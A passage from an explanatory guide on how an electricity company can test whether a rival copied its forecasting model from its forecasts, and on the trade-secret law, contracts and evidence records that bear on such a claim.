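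Subtracting $\bar c$ removes most of what all competent forecasters have in common. A score near 1 means the rival shares the original's peculiarities. An honest model of the same kind has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all $m$ scored controls, so the company needs at least 99 scored controls for a false-accusation rate of 1%, and 999 for 0.1%.

The false-accusation rate a company should accept depends on its other evidence. Suppose the test catches 80% of copies and one rival in 100 has a copy. At a false-accusation rate of 1%, only 45% of accusations would be correct, compared with 89% at 0.1%. If the logs suggest a 50% chance that a particular customer copied the model, 99% of accusations would be correct even at a rate of 1%. A company that tests rivals without prior evidence should therefore require a rate of 0.1% or less.

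These rates hold only if the controls resemble the honest rival. If the suspect is customer 1, the controls must be trained on data from customer 1's meters, which also helped train the original. The test could also miss copies trained largely on true outcomes, as in the air-quality experiment by Takemura and colleagues, because such training corrects the original's mistakes. The audit's substitutes are known copies, so scoring them shows how many copies the test would detect.

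Lodging the windows in advance also protects the rival from false accusations. Liu, Zhang and Szyller (2023) show in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser can construct inputs that make an independently trained model appear stolen. A court would have reason to distrust windows that the accuser chose after seeing the rival's forecasts.

### Trade-secret law and contracts

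In US law, a model is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, according to the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021). The information must also have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. EU law similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances", according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Neither standard requires perfect security, but an owner who let every employee download the model would have a weak claim.

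A thief who breaks into an account to take a model file uses "improper means" under the US trade secret statute. Extracting the model through permitted queries is harder to classify because reverse engineering is not improper under the statute. If 169 permitted queries completely reveal a linear model, a defendant can also argue that others could readily discover it and that it was therefore never a trade secret.

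European law gives more explicit weight to the contract. A recital in the EU's trade secrets directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, treats reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", though other laws can limit such agreements. Article 3 permits someone who lawfully possesses a product to study and test it, provided they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. A customer who has agreed not to copy the model has such a duty if the clause is valid.

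In the US, the effect of such a clause is unsettled. Camilla Hrdy, writing for Rutgers, notes that some courts have treated knowingly breaking terms of use as improper by definition. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls the question open and finds no published decision directly on training a model from another model's outputs.

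The closest decided case is the Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2024), in which competitors used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website that drew on a secret database. The court upheld the finding that this was improper, along with about \$184,000 in compensation and \$368,000 in punitive damages. The law firm Proskauer observes that the court looked at how much of the database the competitors took, and that nobody could feasibly have compiled it without a bot.

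The comparison with a forecaster is imperfect because each insurance quote came from the secret database, whereas a forecast contains none of the model's parameters. Compulife's competitors also took far more quotes than a person could request by hand. But the electricity company's contract provides for a program to make 730,000 calls a year, so a customer who stays within that number has not collected an abnormal amount.

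Lawsuits over AI systems have so far given owners little guidance. OpenEvidence, a medical-AI company, sued three competitors in 2025, alleging that they had used prompts to extract its secrets. It dropped the first suit, against Pathway, after a defendant in another suit bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled the second, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). Neither suit produced a ruling on whether such extraction is improper.

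An owner who suspects a former employee must also connect the theft to the new employer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

The electricity company's best legal protection is therefore a clear contract. It should forbid customers to train a forecasting model on the company's forecasts, share them for that purpose or pool them with another customer's. It should also let an independent expert inspect a suspected copy, because a customer can also use the forecasts to check its own model, and the company cannot tell from the call logs which it did. The contract binds only those who sign it, so against a third party who receives the copy, the company would have to rely on trade-secret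 law and show that the recipient knew, or had reason to know, where it came from.

### Records that serve as evidence

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Access and key policies, with the results of tests | Reasonable measures to keep the model secret |
| Signed hash of each released artifact, with its date | Which model existed, and when |
| File and key logs | Who downloaded or decrypted the artifact |
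| Gateway log | How many forecasts a customer received, and for which meters |
| Extraction audit | How good a copy that number of forecasts could produce |
| Training records and costs | The model's value and the owner's independent work |
| Signed contract | The customer's duty not to copy |

The company should hash the preserved logs on the day it collects them and record everyone who handles them, so that it can answer a claim that someone altered them.

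The extraction audit can help either side. An audit showing that a useful copy takes 500,000 forecasts supports the accusation against a customer who collected 600,000. But if the audit showed that one night's ordinary calls were enough and the company did nothing, the rival can cite it as evidence that the company failed to take reasonable measures. The company should therefore record what it changed after each audit, or why it accepted the risk.
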